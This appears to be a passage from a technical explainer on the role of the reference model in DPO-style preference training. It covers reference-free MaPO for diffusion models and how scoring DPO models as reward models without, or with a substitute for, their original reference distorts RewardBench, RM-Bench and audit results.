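The same debate exists for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024) identifies the problem as reference mismatch, where the reference model's images differ too much from those in the preference data. It tests mismatch with the chosen images using preferences that encourage a new style, and mismatch with the rejected images using preferences that discourage an existing one.

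The proposed method, MaPO, uses no reference. It adds a margin term to the usual denoising loss on the chosen image:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{denoise}}(\text{chosen})+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}}(\text{chosen},\text{rejected})$$

The paper reports that this overcomes both kinds of mismatch. However, the denoising term is the image counterpart of supervised training on chosen responses, which helps a great deal when the chosen text is improbable under the model. The denoising term alone should help as much when the chosen images are in a style the model rarely produces. A fair test of the reference's effect would add the same term to DPO.

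### Using a DPO model as a judge

The reference is also needed after training if someone uses the DPO model as a reward model. The model's implicit reward can rank new responses, but computing it requires the probabilities of those responses under the reference used in training, and some developers release only the final model.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 reward models, including many trained with DPO. Its four main sections contain 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response, and accuracy measures how often a model ranks the better one higher. DPO models were clearly less accurate when scored without the reference. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also found a significant drop when it scored the DPO-trained Tulu 2 13B without its reference, the supervised Tulu 2 13B.

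Simple algebra shows what goes wrong. Let Δ_s be the margin under a substitute reference. The difference between the two responses' scores is then

$$\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_s)=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\Delta_s)$$

The first part on the right is the correct score difference. The second is the error, which is beta times how much more the true reference favors the chosen response than the substitute does. Here are three pairs, with the differences before multiplying by beta. A positive number means the score ranks the pair correctly.

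| Policy margin | True reference margin | Substitute's margin | Score with the true reference | With the substitute | With no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −30 | −25 | +15 | +10 | −15 |
| −15 | −30 | +5 | +15 | −20 | −15 |
| +10 | +20 | +18 | −10 | −8 | +10 |

A substitute reference works if its margins are close to the original reference's, even if its probabilities are all much lower. With no reference, the error equals the original reference's entire margin. In the last row, that error happens to correct a mistake, because the original reference ranked the pair better than preference training did.

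These errors can be large. If reference margins varied around zero as widely as Yang and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback, and DPO had raised every policy margin by 20, scoring without the reference would reverse about a third of the verdicts. Scoring with a substitute whose margins differed from the true reference's with a standard deviation of 10 would reverse only about 2 percent.

The earlier measurements of ranking accuracy show the same effect in real models, since ranking by plain probability is scoring without a reference. Leaving out the reference lowered Mistral's accuracy by 22 points after DPO at a beta of 0.1, but by only 6 points at 0.005. The reference matters less for scoring when training moves the model farther from it.

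### Setting a missing reference to 1

When the reference model is unavailable, *RM-Bench* sets the reference probability to 1 for every response, as does *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). This isn't a valid distribution, but the comparison depends only on the ratio of the two responses' reference probabilities, so it is equivalent to using a uniform reference.

This convention suits a model trained with a uniform reference, and it suits a SimPO model if the log-probability is also divided by length. It can badly distort a DPO model's benchmark results. *RM-Bench* tests whether style misleads a reward model. In its hard comparisons, the better response has a plainer style than the worse one. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the long, formatted wrong ones 489. If a model gives both an average log-probability of −0.6 per token, their totals are −24 and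 −293, so the correct answer scores much higher. In the easy comparisons, where the correct answer is the long one, it scores lower by a similar amount. The model would therefore appear unaffected by style in the hard comparisons and fail the easy ones, regardless of what the answers said.

A missing reference affects Zang and colleagues' audit in another way. They measure how much a reward model's confidence, the logistic function of the score difference, falls when they alter prompts or responses, for example by lengthening or translating responses. These changes also alter the reference margin. At a beta of 0.1, a correct score difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and an error of −20 in the margin lowers it to 0.50. An apparent weakness in the reward model could therefore come from the missing reference.

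Among the audited DPO models, making chat responses longer substantially reduced the confidence of SOLAR 10.7B Instruct, with an effect size of 0.77 (the average reduction divided by its standard deviation), compared with 0.09 for Tulu 2 13B. The models may really differ, but the comparison is fair only if both scores use the correct reference models.

Even with the right reference, a DPO model's accuracy at judging preferences can vary widely between test sets. After DPO, Tulu 2 70B scored 97.5 percent on RewardBench's chat section but 52.8 percent on older preference test sets, where the leading classifiers scored above 70. Lambert and colleagues conclude that DPO models generalize poorly to those sets.

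If the original reference is unavailable, averaging log-probabilities per token removes most of the effect of length, but Chen and colleagues found such rankings only slightly better than chance. The supervised model from the same training recipe is a better substitute if it is public. A base model is riskier because the score then also includes everything that supervised training changed. Someone who only needs a useful judge can try several substitutes on a few hundred labeled pairs and keep the most accurate one. Measuring what DPO taught the model, however, requires the original reference.
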